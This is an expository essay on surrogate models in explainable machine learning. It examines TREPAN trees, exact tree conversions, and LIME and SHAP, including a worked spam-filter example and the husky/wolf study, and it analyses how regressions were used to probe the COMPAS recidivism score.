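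Fidelity of 85.7% on promoters means the tree and the network give different answers on about one test case in seven. In those cases, the path through the tree leads to a decision the network did not make.

The agreement between the tree and the network is partly a by-product of accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Repeating the network's mistakes is a better sign of imitation. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the figures in the table determine how often both are wrong. The tree repeats about nine in ten of the network's mistakes on heart disease, but only about four in ten on promoters. Some shared mistakes will be on cases that any model would be likely to get wrong. The paper gives no fidelity figures for the C4.5 trees, which would have shown how much agreement to expect from a tree trained without the network's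 outputs.

### "Concept description" and "explanation"

Craven and Shavlik call their tree a "concept description", where the concept is the function the network computes. They don't call it an explanation, but they do say that people who are to trust a learning system "must understand how it arrives at its decisions", and a match between outputs can't provide that understanding.

Craven's thesis likewise defines rule extraction as producing a "description" that "closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". He uses the word "explanation" when listing reasons for wanting models that people can understand. Sometimes, he writes, people don't need a complete description of a model but want to know why it classified a particular case as it did, and an understandable model can supply the answer. This is clearly true when a tree made the classification, but if a network made it, the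 tree's reasons may not be the network's. Craven says that he chose the name TREPAN for its metaphorical connotation (to trepan is to drill a hole in someone's skull), but that it also stands for "Trees parroting networks". The second meaning suits the algorithm better, because TREPAN does not examine the inside of the network.

Later work called its approximations explanations without testing them more strictly. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, fit short sets of if-then rules to a black box and call them explanations. They measure fidelity by whether the rules and the black box assign the same labels, yet they describe the rules as the decision logic "employed by the black box model".

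### What a TREPAN tree shows about the network

TREPAN's made-up inputs are small experiments, like the artificial loan applicants with random postcode flags. Because TREPAN draws the features independently, it can separate the effects of two features that are correlated in real data, which gives evidence about causes.

The amount of this evidence in a tree depends on the dataset. The heart-disease experiments had about 270 training examples each, so more than 700 of the 1,000 examples behind the first question were made up. The protein-coding experiments had about 15,000 training examples, so the first question needed no made-up ones. The published fidelity scores were measured on real test cases, in which the features are again correlated. A score of 94.1% therefore doesn't measure how well the tree predicts what the network would do if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

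Independent sampling also has a drawback, because it produces combinations that never occur, such as a young patient with the test results of a very old one. The network was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but TREPAN may use some of its 15 questions to reproduce them. The version in Craven's thesis builds a new model of the distribution of examples at each node in the tree.

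None of this is evidence about how a network computes its output from its inputs. The networks in these experiments had up to 40 hidden units, all of which contribute to the output at once. The tree has nothing corresponding to these units and reaches its answer through a sequence of tests. At best, it could causally explain the output in terms of the inputs, and only where it agrees with the network.

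### Trees that match on every input

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish empirical surrogates such as TREPAN's, which match the black box on a finite set of examples, from "faithful" ones, which match it on every possible input. They use "faithful" to mean perfect fidelity, not mechanistic faithfulness.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) builds exact surrogates for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that classify by majority vote. Each question in a forest compares one feature with a threshold. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the vote is the same everywhere inside a box. A single tree that uses the same thresholds can therefore reproduce the forest exactly, and the paper's algorithm searches for the smallest such tree.

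The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard. In practice, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features, but datasets with up to 17 features were manageable when the forest had ten shallow trees. On a breast-cancer dataset, it took 39 seconds to find the tree with the fewest levels and 23 minutes to find the one with the fewest leaves.

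The exact trees were often too large to read. Those with the fewest levels averaged 567 leaves, compared with 51 in the whole forest, though on one of the six datasets the exact tree was smaller than the forest. Much of the extra size came from parts of the input space that contained no training examples, including impossible combinations such as a pregnant man. Removing those parts reduced the average to 33 leaves and barely changed accuracy, but the trees were no longer guaranteed to match the forest exactly. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise in which the surrogate has to match the forest exactly only on plausible inputs.

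Exact trees also exist for many neural networks. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, in which values pass only from input towards output, has an exactly equivalent tree. The tree can have one level for each unit that tests whether the unit is on, so its size can double with every unit added, reaching about a million leaves for twenty units.

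Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the conversion manageable by building only the branches that the training data reach and adding others when new inputs require them. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Each question in the tree still involves a weighted sum of many features, and they accept that the trees may be too complex to understand directly.

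An exact surrogate correctly predicts how the output would change under any change to the inputs, and in that respect it fully meets Woodward's test. But it need not follow the black box's steps. For the breast-cancer forests, Vidal and colleagues found exact trees with about 12 levels and 2,279 leaves, and others with 18 levels and 890 leaves. Both kinds match the forest on every input, although they use different splits in a different order, and neither runs ten trees and counts their votes as the forest does. In another example, the first split in the exact tree was not the first split in any of the forest's trees.

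The trees that Monke and colleagues build do keep some of the network's structure, since each question in a tree corresponds to a hidden unit. We know this because they construct the trees from the network's weights, and we could not have learned it by comparing the tree's outputs with the network's.

### Using the tree in place of the network

Sometimes the best use of a surrogate is to replace the black box. If a hospital used the heart-disease tree to classify patients, the explanation for each classification would be the path the tree actually followed. The tree would be 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the network, making about 8 more errors among the 303 cases, but it would still be more accurate than a tree learned directly from the data. Its 94.1% fidelity to the network would no longer matter, because nobody would be using the tree to explain the network's decisions.

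Breiman and Shang proposed the original "born-again" trees for this purpose in 1996, as simpler replacements for collections of trees. After pruning, Vidal and colleagues' 33-leaf trees are no longer guaranteed to match the forest exactly. That is a defect if they are meant to explain the forest, but if they replace it, what matters is their accuracy, which averaged 80.3%, against 80.4% for the forests.

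*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents a way to convert a network that controls a machine or process into a tree that gives the same output for every input, so the tree is as accurate as the network.

Replacement can also be partial. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which a readable set of rules decides the cases it covers and a black box decides the rest. They define a model's "transparency" as the share of cases decided by the rules. For those cases the rules are the reason for the decision, but the other cases still need a separate explanation of the black box.

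## LIME and SHAP: local approximations defined as explanations

A TREPAN tree imitates a network over all its inputs, but someone affected by a model usually wants to know about a single output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two popular methods for this. Both fit a local surrogate and present it as a list of features with weights. The papers that introduced them define an explanation as a model of this kind, so their surrogates count as explanations whether or not the weights identify what caused the output.

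### How LIME produces its weights

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) begin by describing the original input as a row of on/off features, all of them on. In a text, each feature is a word, and switching it off deletes the word. In an image, each feature is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching it off turns the patch grey. These features need not be the ones the black box uses. A text classifier may turn words into long strings of numbers, but LIME still reports words, because people can read them.

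LIME then works as follows:

1. Make N altered copies of the input by switching off random sets of features.
2. Run the black box *f* on each copy z and record f(z), for example the probability of one class.
3. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x.
4. Choose at most K features, and find the linear model *g* of those features that makes this sum as small as possible:

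Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy z. The formula for π is called the distance kernel, and σ is its width. A copy at distance σ from the original counts 37% as much as an unaltered copy, and one at distance 2σ counts 2% as much.

LIME follows the general method for a local surrogate, with a cap of K features as the complexity penalty. Finding the best K features would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes for one from Inception, Google's image-recognition network.

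Running *f* on each altered copy is a small experiment on the black box, as it was with TREPAN's made-up inputs, so LIME starts with good causal evidence about how *f* responds to its input. But the user sees only K numbers, which summarise thousands of results by assuming that the features' effects add up.

### The definition of an explanation as a model

Ribeiro and colleagues use "explanation" in two senses in their LIME paper. Early on, to explain a prediction is to present text or images that give "qualitative understanding of the relationship" between parts of the input and the prediction. In the mathematics, they write "we define an explanation as a model *g*", where *g* comes from a class of potentially readable models such as linear models or decision trees. The first sense is about what a person comes to understand, but *g* would exist even if nobody read it.

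The second definition doesn't require *g* to resemble *f*. Fidelity matters only later, when LIME selects the best *g*. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, makes approximation part of the definition. It defines an "explanation model" as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". *midr* (2025) still applies the term to both LIME and SHAP.

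Lundberg and Lee argue that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler approximation because people cannot understand the original. However, such an approximation, like a TREPAN tree, did not produce the outputs it is supposed to explain. Under their definition, the postcode rule for the invented lender is an explanation model because it is readable and agrees with the lender's model on 95% of applicants.

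The word "explanation" was attractive because users wanted reasons for a model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people won't use a model they don't trust, and that they can judge a prediction better if they understand the reasoning behind it. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu.

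People often give reasons this way, as a few considerations for and against, some more important than others. A surrogate with thousands of terms might approximate the model better, but few people would see it as a list of reasons. The caption to the flu example goes further and describes the list as "the symptoms in the patient's history that led to the prediction". This is a causal claim, which a good fit alone doesn't establish. Critics later proposed dropping the word "explanation" for such approximations.

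### How SHAP divides an output among features

SHAP also uses on/off features and a linear surrogate:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

The constant φ₀ is a baseline output, and φᵢ is the credit that feature i receives for moving the output away from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and five other methods use surrogates of this form. They then set three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the credits add up to exactly f(x).
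- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its credit does not fall.

Only one set of credits meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. For m features, the formula is:

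φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are on. The sum equals the average change in output when feature i is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching on all the features one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee also prove that a weighted regression like LIME's gives the Shapley values if a particular formula replaces LIME's distance kernel. That formula gives infinite weight to the input with every feature on and the input with every feature off, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly on both. They call LIME's kernel a heuristic choice and show that using it can violate local accuracy or consistency.

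The uniqueness proof is a strong argument for SHAP if the aim is to divide credit. But none of the three conditions requires φᵢ to equal the drop in output from switching feature i off. Lundberg and Lee's user study contains an example where the two have opposite signs. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked 30 people to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms.

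Relative to a patient with neither symptom, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. For fever, this is the average of two cases: it raises the score by 5 if it comes first and lowers it by 3 if it comes second. Giving each symptom 1 is a sensible way to share credit, and Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. But anyone who read fever's +1 as an effect would expect curing the fever to lower this patient's score, when it would raise it from 2 to 5.

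### One black box with several lists of weights

A spam filter with a single rule can show how much the weights depend on the method. Suppose the filter outputs 1 if a message contains both "free" and "prize" and 0 otherwise, and the message being explained contains both. There are four combinations to try: both words present, only "free" deleted, only "prize" deleted, and both deleted.

The table shows the weight each word receives from three linear fits and from the Shapley values, and the outputs each surrogate predicts. Every fit includes a constant term.

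| | Weight of each word | Output with both words | Output with one deleted | Output with both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter itself | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four combinations count equally | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Nearer combinations count more | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.13 | −0.67 |
| "Both deleted" doesn't count | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second fit multiplies the squared error by 1 for the original message, 0.5 for each message with one word deleted, and 0.1 for the message with both deleted. If w is the weight of each word and c is the constant, the fit minimises (c + 2w − 1)² + 2 × 0.5 × (c + w)² + 0.1 × c², which gives w = 0.8 and c = −0.67. For the Shapley values, the baseline is a message with neither word. Adding the first word doesn't change the output and adding the second raises it by 1, so each word's average over the two orders is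 0.5.

Deleting either word alone changes the filter's output from 1 to 0. Only the fit that ignores the double deletion gets this right, but it predicts that deleting both words would change the output by 2, when the true change is 1. No list of additive weights can match all three changes, because additive weights make the effect of deleting both words equal to the sum of the separate effects.

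Mittelstadt and colleagues compare LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT by picturing the combinations of features as the corners of a cube (or a square, if there are only two features). An edge joins two corners that differ in one feature. LIME uses all the corners and gives more weight to those nearer the original input. They describe DeepLIFT, which traces contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, as a fit to only the edges that meet at the original input. SHAP averages over all the edges on which a given feature changes.

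For the spam filter, each word has two edges. Deleting "free" changes the output by 1 if "prize" is present and by 0 if it isn't. A fit to the nearest edges gives "free" a weight of 1, while SHAP averages the two changes and gives it 0.5. LIME's weight depends on the kernel and is 0.8 in the table.

This picture simplifies DeepLIFT and SHAP. DeepLIFT's contributions must add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. That difference is 1 here if the reference message contains neither word, so DeepLIFT can't give both words a weight of 1, although a pure nearest-edge fit does. SHAP's average weights the edges unequally when there are more than two features. With three, each feature has four edges. The edges where it is turned on first and last count for a third each, and the two in between count for a sixth each.

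Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that none of these weightings is better than the others a priori. That is true until someone specifies what the weights are for. Someone who wants to know what removing one word from this message would do needs the nearest edges, because only those edges contain the answer. But the nearest edges can mislead. If the filter instead reacted to either word, deleting only one would change nothing, and a nearest-edge fit would give both words a weight of 0 even though nothing else triggers the filter. The Shapley values would again be 0.5 each.

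### The choice of baseline

All these methods have to specify what "off" means. That is easy for a word in a message, but a loan application can't lack a salary. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that one can only compare the applicant's salary with another salary, and it is unclear which to choose. Images have the same problem. Grey areas of a picture seem to have no effect if "off" means grey, while only fine texture seems to matter if it means blurred, as though colour had no effect on the classifier.

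SHAP's baseline is the model's average output over the data, so the credits for one message also depend on the other messages in the data. Suppose each of the two words occurs in half of all messages, independently of the other. The spam filter's average output is then 0.25, and each word in our message gets a credit of 0.375. If each word occurs in 90% of messages, the average output is 0.81 and each word gets only 0.095. The filter and the message are the same in both cases, and deleting either word still changes the output from 1 to 0.

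Correlated features cause a more serious problem. When only some features are known, Lundberg and Lee define the model's output as the average over inputs that share those known features. Under that definition, a feature the model never uses can receive credit if it is correlated with one the model does use.

The invented lender's model uses only income, but income and the postcode flag agree for 95% of applicants. Suppose an approved applicant's flag is on. Before we know anything about them, the chance of approval is 0.5. Learning that the flag is on raises it to 0.95, and learning that their income is above the line raises it to 1. If we learn the flag first, it adds 0.45, and if we learn it second, it adds nothing, so its credit is the average, 0.225. By the same method, income gets 0.275, so the flag receives 45% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

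To make the calculation easier, Lundberg and Lee also let the user treat the features as independent. The flag then gets a credit of 0 and income gets the full 0.5, which matches what the lender's model uses. The drawback, as with TREPAN, is that the method may try combinations of features that never occur in practice. The SHAP values reported for this applicant could therefore assign the postcode some credit or none, depending on an option the applicant is unlikely to hear about.

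### The husky and wolf study

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

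They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which displayed the patches that counted most towards each prediction, and asked again.

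| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The surrogate helped here because the students needed to know only whether the classifier was responding to the animal or to the background. The classifier's dependence on snow was strong and simple, so most reasonable weightings would have picked out the snowy patches. LIME had also found those patches by greying them out and recording the change in output, which is evidence of what affected the prediction. The students had guessed at several patterns before seeing the explanations. In David Lewis's terms, LIME gave them information about the causal history of the prediction that ruled out most of their guesses.

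The students had to use their own knowledge to interpret the highlighted patches. They knew that snow is not part of a wolf, and their training had taught them that a classifier can rely on an accidental pattern. If the classifier had relied on something they couldn't recognise as irrelevant, the patches might have reassured them.

The study was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. It also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and no good classifier that the students should have kept trusting. The results therefore don't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious.

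Another experiment in the LIME paper used a classifier trained to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. It was 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME's explanations of its predictions included words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects.

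Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark words in LIME's lists that the classifier should not use. They deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process with new people, for three rounds in all. The work took under 11 minutes per final classifier and removed about 200 words, and the new classifiers were more accurate on the outside pages. This is better evidence than a change of opinion because people used the lists to improve the classifiers.

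### Tests on models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough to check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review. They could see which words a model had used, so they counted how many of them appeared in LIME's list of ten. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that LIME's explanations are faithful to the models.

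One rival method deleted words one at a time, always choosing the word with the largest effect. It did about as well as some others on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often changes nothing. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once.

But recall, the share of the true features that a method finds, is a lenient measure that doesn't penalise extra words. If a model used six words for a review and LIME listed those six plus four irrelevant ones, recall would be 100%. Recall also ignores the size of the weights. All the surrogates for the spam filter get a perfect score because they find both words, although their weights range from 0.5 to 1.

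The test also covered only models that people can read without LIME. One of the black boxes in the paper's other experiments was a forest of 1,000 trees that works on numerical codes for words, and nobody has a list of its true features. The tested models also used the presence or absence of words as their features, which are the same features that LIME switches on and off. In other cases, LIME's features may not capture what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", whose predictions no list of patches can explain. They also warn that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user.

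### Trees and splines as local surrogates

Much recent work tries to improve that fit. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list fifteen versions of LIME, including the original and their own, ten of which use some form of linear model. Their version starts with an ordinary decision tree, replaces its yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, and then adjusts those splits to fit the black box more closely. They report consistently better fidelity than with the usual surrogates.

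A plain tree that splits on whether "free" and "prize" are present reproduces all four of the spam filter's outputs, so it correctly predicts the effect of any deletion. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) generalises this. An image divided into ten patches has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off combinations, so one can run the black box on all of them and build a tree with a leaf for each. The tree then matches the black box perfectly on those combinations, but it could still be wrong about other changes to the image, such as covering the same patches with a different colour.

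Smaller trees also had better fidelity than LIME in Sokol and Flach's tests on images and tabular data, at about two thirds of LIME's complexity. They measured complexity as a fraction of the maximum possible, using depth for trees and the number of non-zero weights for LIME. In their pilot study, eight people used both methods to predict how the presence of one object in an image would affect the black box's confidence about another. People answered 25% more questions correctly with the trees, yet everyone rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the trees difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach suggest that people misread LIME's weights and were overconfident. Eight people are too few to settle this, but the result is worrying because LIME's format was chosen for being easy to read.

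Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, change both the surrogate and the sampling. Their surrogate is a spline, which joins straight pieces at points where the slope changes. They draw most copies from close to the input, rather than drawing them widely and giving the distant ones less weight. On five datasets, the typical gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the black box's was on average 64.8% smaller than LIME's.

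Much of that gain seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method, uses the same kind of sampling but keeps a linear surrogate, and its gap was already 47% smaller than LIME's. Shrestha and colleagues also argue that LIME's default kernel width for tabular data, 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, is too large to count as local. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset, LIME's gap was 0.499 at the default width and 0.064 at a width of 0.1. Their own method's gap was 0.202 at the default width, so a surrogate can clearly improve on LIME and still miss the black box's probability by 20 percentage points.

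### Fidelity depends on where one measures it

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure fidelity with R², computed on altered copies of the input:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between *f* and *g*) / (sum of squared gaps between *f* and its own average)

A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that does no better than always predicting the average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score depends on which copies are used to calculate it. The spam filter surrogate that gives each word a weight of 1 has an R² of 1 on the original message and the two copies with one word deleted. Adding the copy with both words deleted lowers the R² to −0.33.

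In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) found the same kind of dependence in an experiment with a small neural network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost evenly split between the classes and fitted a local surrogate around each. The average squared gap between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the overall average.

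Burger also scored each surrogate against a constant prediction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant. The surrogates scored 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 near the point. A user who saw only the first figure would trust the surrogate too much near the point it was supposed to explain.

The altered copies can also be unrealistic. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in a set of census records, and 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. LIME's own sampler, used on a different set of six features, produced only 0.2% impossible records, but a detector for unusual records flagged 36% of its copies, compared with 10% of real records. Unrealistic records are useful for finding out how a model responds to every possible change, but less useful for describing how it treats real people.

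In the last experiment, Burger trained a random forest on the census data as the black box and fitted LIME-style linear surrogates for 250 records. For each record, Burger fitted one surrogate to a sample of similar real records and others after shuffling some or all of the sample's columns, which breaks up the correlations between features. Shuffling changed which feature had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% for drawing a new sample. Yet the average squared gap on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

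With LIME's own sampler, the top feature was different in 90% of cases and the gap rose to 0.0172. That sampler differs from the others in several ways, so Burger does not attribute the change to any one of them. The result with shuffled samples is more troubling. For roughly one record in six, a person would have received a different "main reason" for the same output of the same model, even though the surrogates' fidelity scores were almost the same.

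## COMPAS: a regression that imitates a secret risk score

LIME and SHAP run a black box on altered inputs. Outsiders can't do that with COMPAS, a score that courts in many parts of the United States use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They only have records of people it has already scored. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to such records and reported a racial disparity. Researchers still disagree about whether that regression revealed anything about how COMPAS works.

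### What goes into the score

Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The software scores people from 1 to 10 on several risks, including recidivism (committing another crime) and violent recidivism. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida, where ProPublica got its data, uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

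Northpointe collects answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records. ProPublica reported that the company disclosed the basics of its formula, including education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 answers concern a person's needs, and the risk model does not use them as predictors.

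Northpointe's guide for practitioners contains a formula for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduce in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. With separate letters for the weights, it is:

raw score = −a × age − b × age at first arrest + c × history of violence + d × vocation and education + e × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, each combining several answers. The general recidivism score uses the same two age terms, plus subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. The software then turns the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in the local population. Race is not in the formula, but some questions may be closely related to it, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

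### What ProPublica claimed

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. It adds up weighted inputs to give the log-odds that a defendant received a medium or high score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

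The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61. The resulting percentage increase in probability depends on the starting point. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior crimes and a felony charge, who did not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher.

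That matches ProPublica's headline figure. After adjusting for sex, age, earlier crimes and later reoffending, it reported that black defendants were "45 percent more likely" than white defendants to receive a higher score. But the percentage depends on the defendant. If both men had ten prior crimes, their chances of a higher score would be 76.2% and 83.8%, a relative difference of only 10%. On the violence score, ProPublica reported that black defendants were 77% more likely to be rated higher.

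ProPublica presented the regression as a test for racial disparities and called race "quite predictive of a higher score". This describes a pattern in the scores and does not imply that the software receives a defendant's race. The regression also could not be a copy of COMPAS's procedure, because one of its inputs is what the person did in the two years after being scored. Including that input helps measure a disparity because it allows the regression to compare people who later behaved alike.

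### The separate dispute over error rates

ProPublica's best-known finding didn't use a surrogate at all. It compared the scores of 7,214 defendants directly with what they did next:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

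equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued that the right test is predictive parity, which requires a higher score to mean about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS comes close to passing that test, as the last row of the table shows.

Both sides' figures can be right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% and 39% in these data. When the rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have both predictive parity and equal false positive and false negative rates. (The 51% and 39% need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year data.) The two sides disagree about what fairness requires, and publishing the formula would not resolve that. The argument over the regression, by contrast, is about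 what COMPAS computes.

### Reconstructing the effect of age

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors tried to recover part of the formula. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a raw score. So among 30-year-olds, the lowest score should belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and whose answers are the least risky on every subscale. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age with nearly everything else removed. Under the published formula, these scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

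Rudin and colleagues found a curve. They conjectured that age contributes roughly the following to the general recidivism score:

- up to age 33.26: −0.056 × age − 0.179
- from 33.26 to 50.02: −0.032 × age − 0.963
- from 50.02: −0.021 × age − 1.541

Ten more years would lower a young adult's raw score by 0.56 but lower the score of someone over 50 by only 0.21.

This curve is a surrogate for one part of COMPAS, fitted to 100 people with no known criminal involvement. Two findings support it besides its close fit. At many ages, several of these people had exactly the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if their unseen survey answers were raising their scores by different amounts. The curve also barely changed when the researchers used at most 150 people of each age, so it doesn't seem to result from having more defendants at some ages than at others.

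Northpointe's reply lends some support to the curve that Rudin, Wang and Coker drew, but does not confirm that particular curve. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes the reply, in which the company said that its guide gave a "clearly informal description" of the score and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker took this to mean that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly.

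The curve gives a reason to doubt ProPublica's race coefficient. The 2018 paper wrongly says that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. In the published version, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) correctly criticise ProPublica's three age bands instead. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, so ProPublica's regression treats them as equal. On the conjectured curve, however, the raw score is 0.34 higher at 27 than at 33. The race coefficient could include some of that difference.

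How much is unclear. Rudin and her co-authors reran ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and got a larger race coefficient, 0.521, but they kept the same age bands. A rerun with exact ages would have tested their criticism more directly.

### Predicting the rest of the score with and without race

Rudin and her co-authors instead subtracted the age curve from each general recidivism score and tried to predict what was left. They used age, age at first arrest and criminal history, first without race and then with it. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between the predicted and actual values, in raw-score points:

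| | Error without race | Error with race | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.009 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.008 |

The figures in the 2020 version differ by at most 0.002. From these small differences, Rudin and her co-authors conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

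But including race lowers the error in all four models, and in all four models of the violence score. A small fall in the average error is also compatible with a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose there were two racial groups of equal size and the linear model's improvement came from a fixed gap between them. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, a gap of d points would reduce the squared error by d²/4. The squared error fell from 0.327 to 0.316, so the gap would be about 0.21 points, or larger if race were correlated with the other inputs. On the conjectured age curve, for someone under 33, that equals the effect of being nearly four years younger. It could matter to a defendant near the boundary between low and medium risk.

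Such a gap would not show that COMPAS uses race. Rudin and colleagues lacked all 12 items in the vocation and education subscale and all 10 in the substance abuse subscale. They expected both subscales to be highly correlated with race, so race could improve the predictions by standing in for the missing answers. They acknowledged that nobody outside the company can check their conjectures.

Another of their results depended on which data they used. Once they removed the effect of age, criminal history predicted surprisingly little of the remaining score. They suggested several possible reasons, including flawed records, heavy reliance on survey answers and errors in calculating COMPAS scores. But they had counted criminal charges, and Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer.

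### A transparent imitation of COMPAS

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) had already built a global surrogate for COMPAS. Their "mimic model" adds up a separate curve for each input, so a reader can see how the predicted score changes with age or the number of prior crimes. They trained a second model of the same kind to predict who reoffended. Where the two models' curves differ, COMPAS may be giving a factor more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

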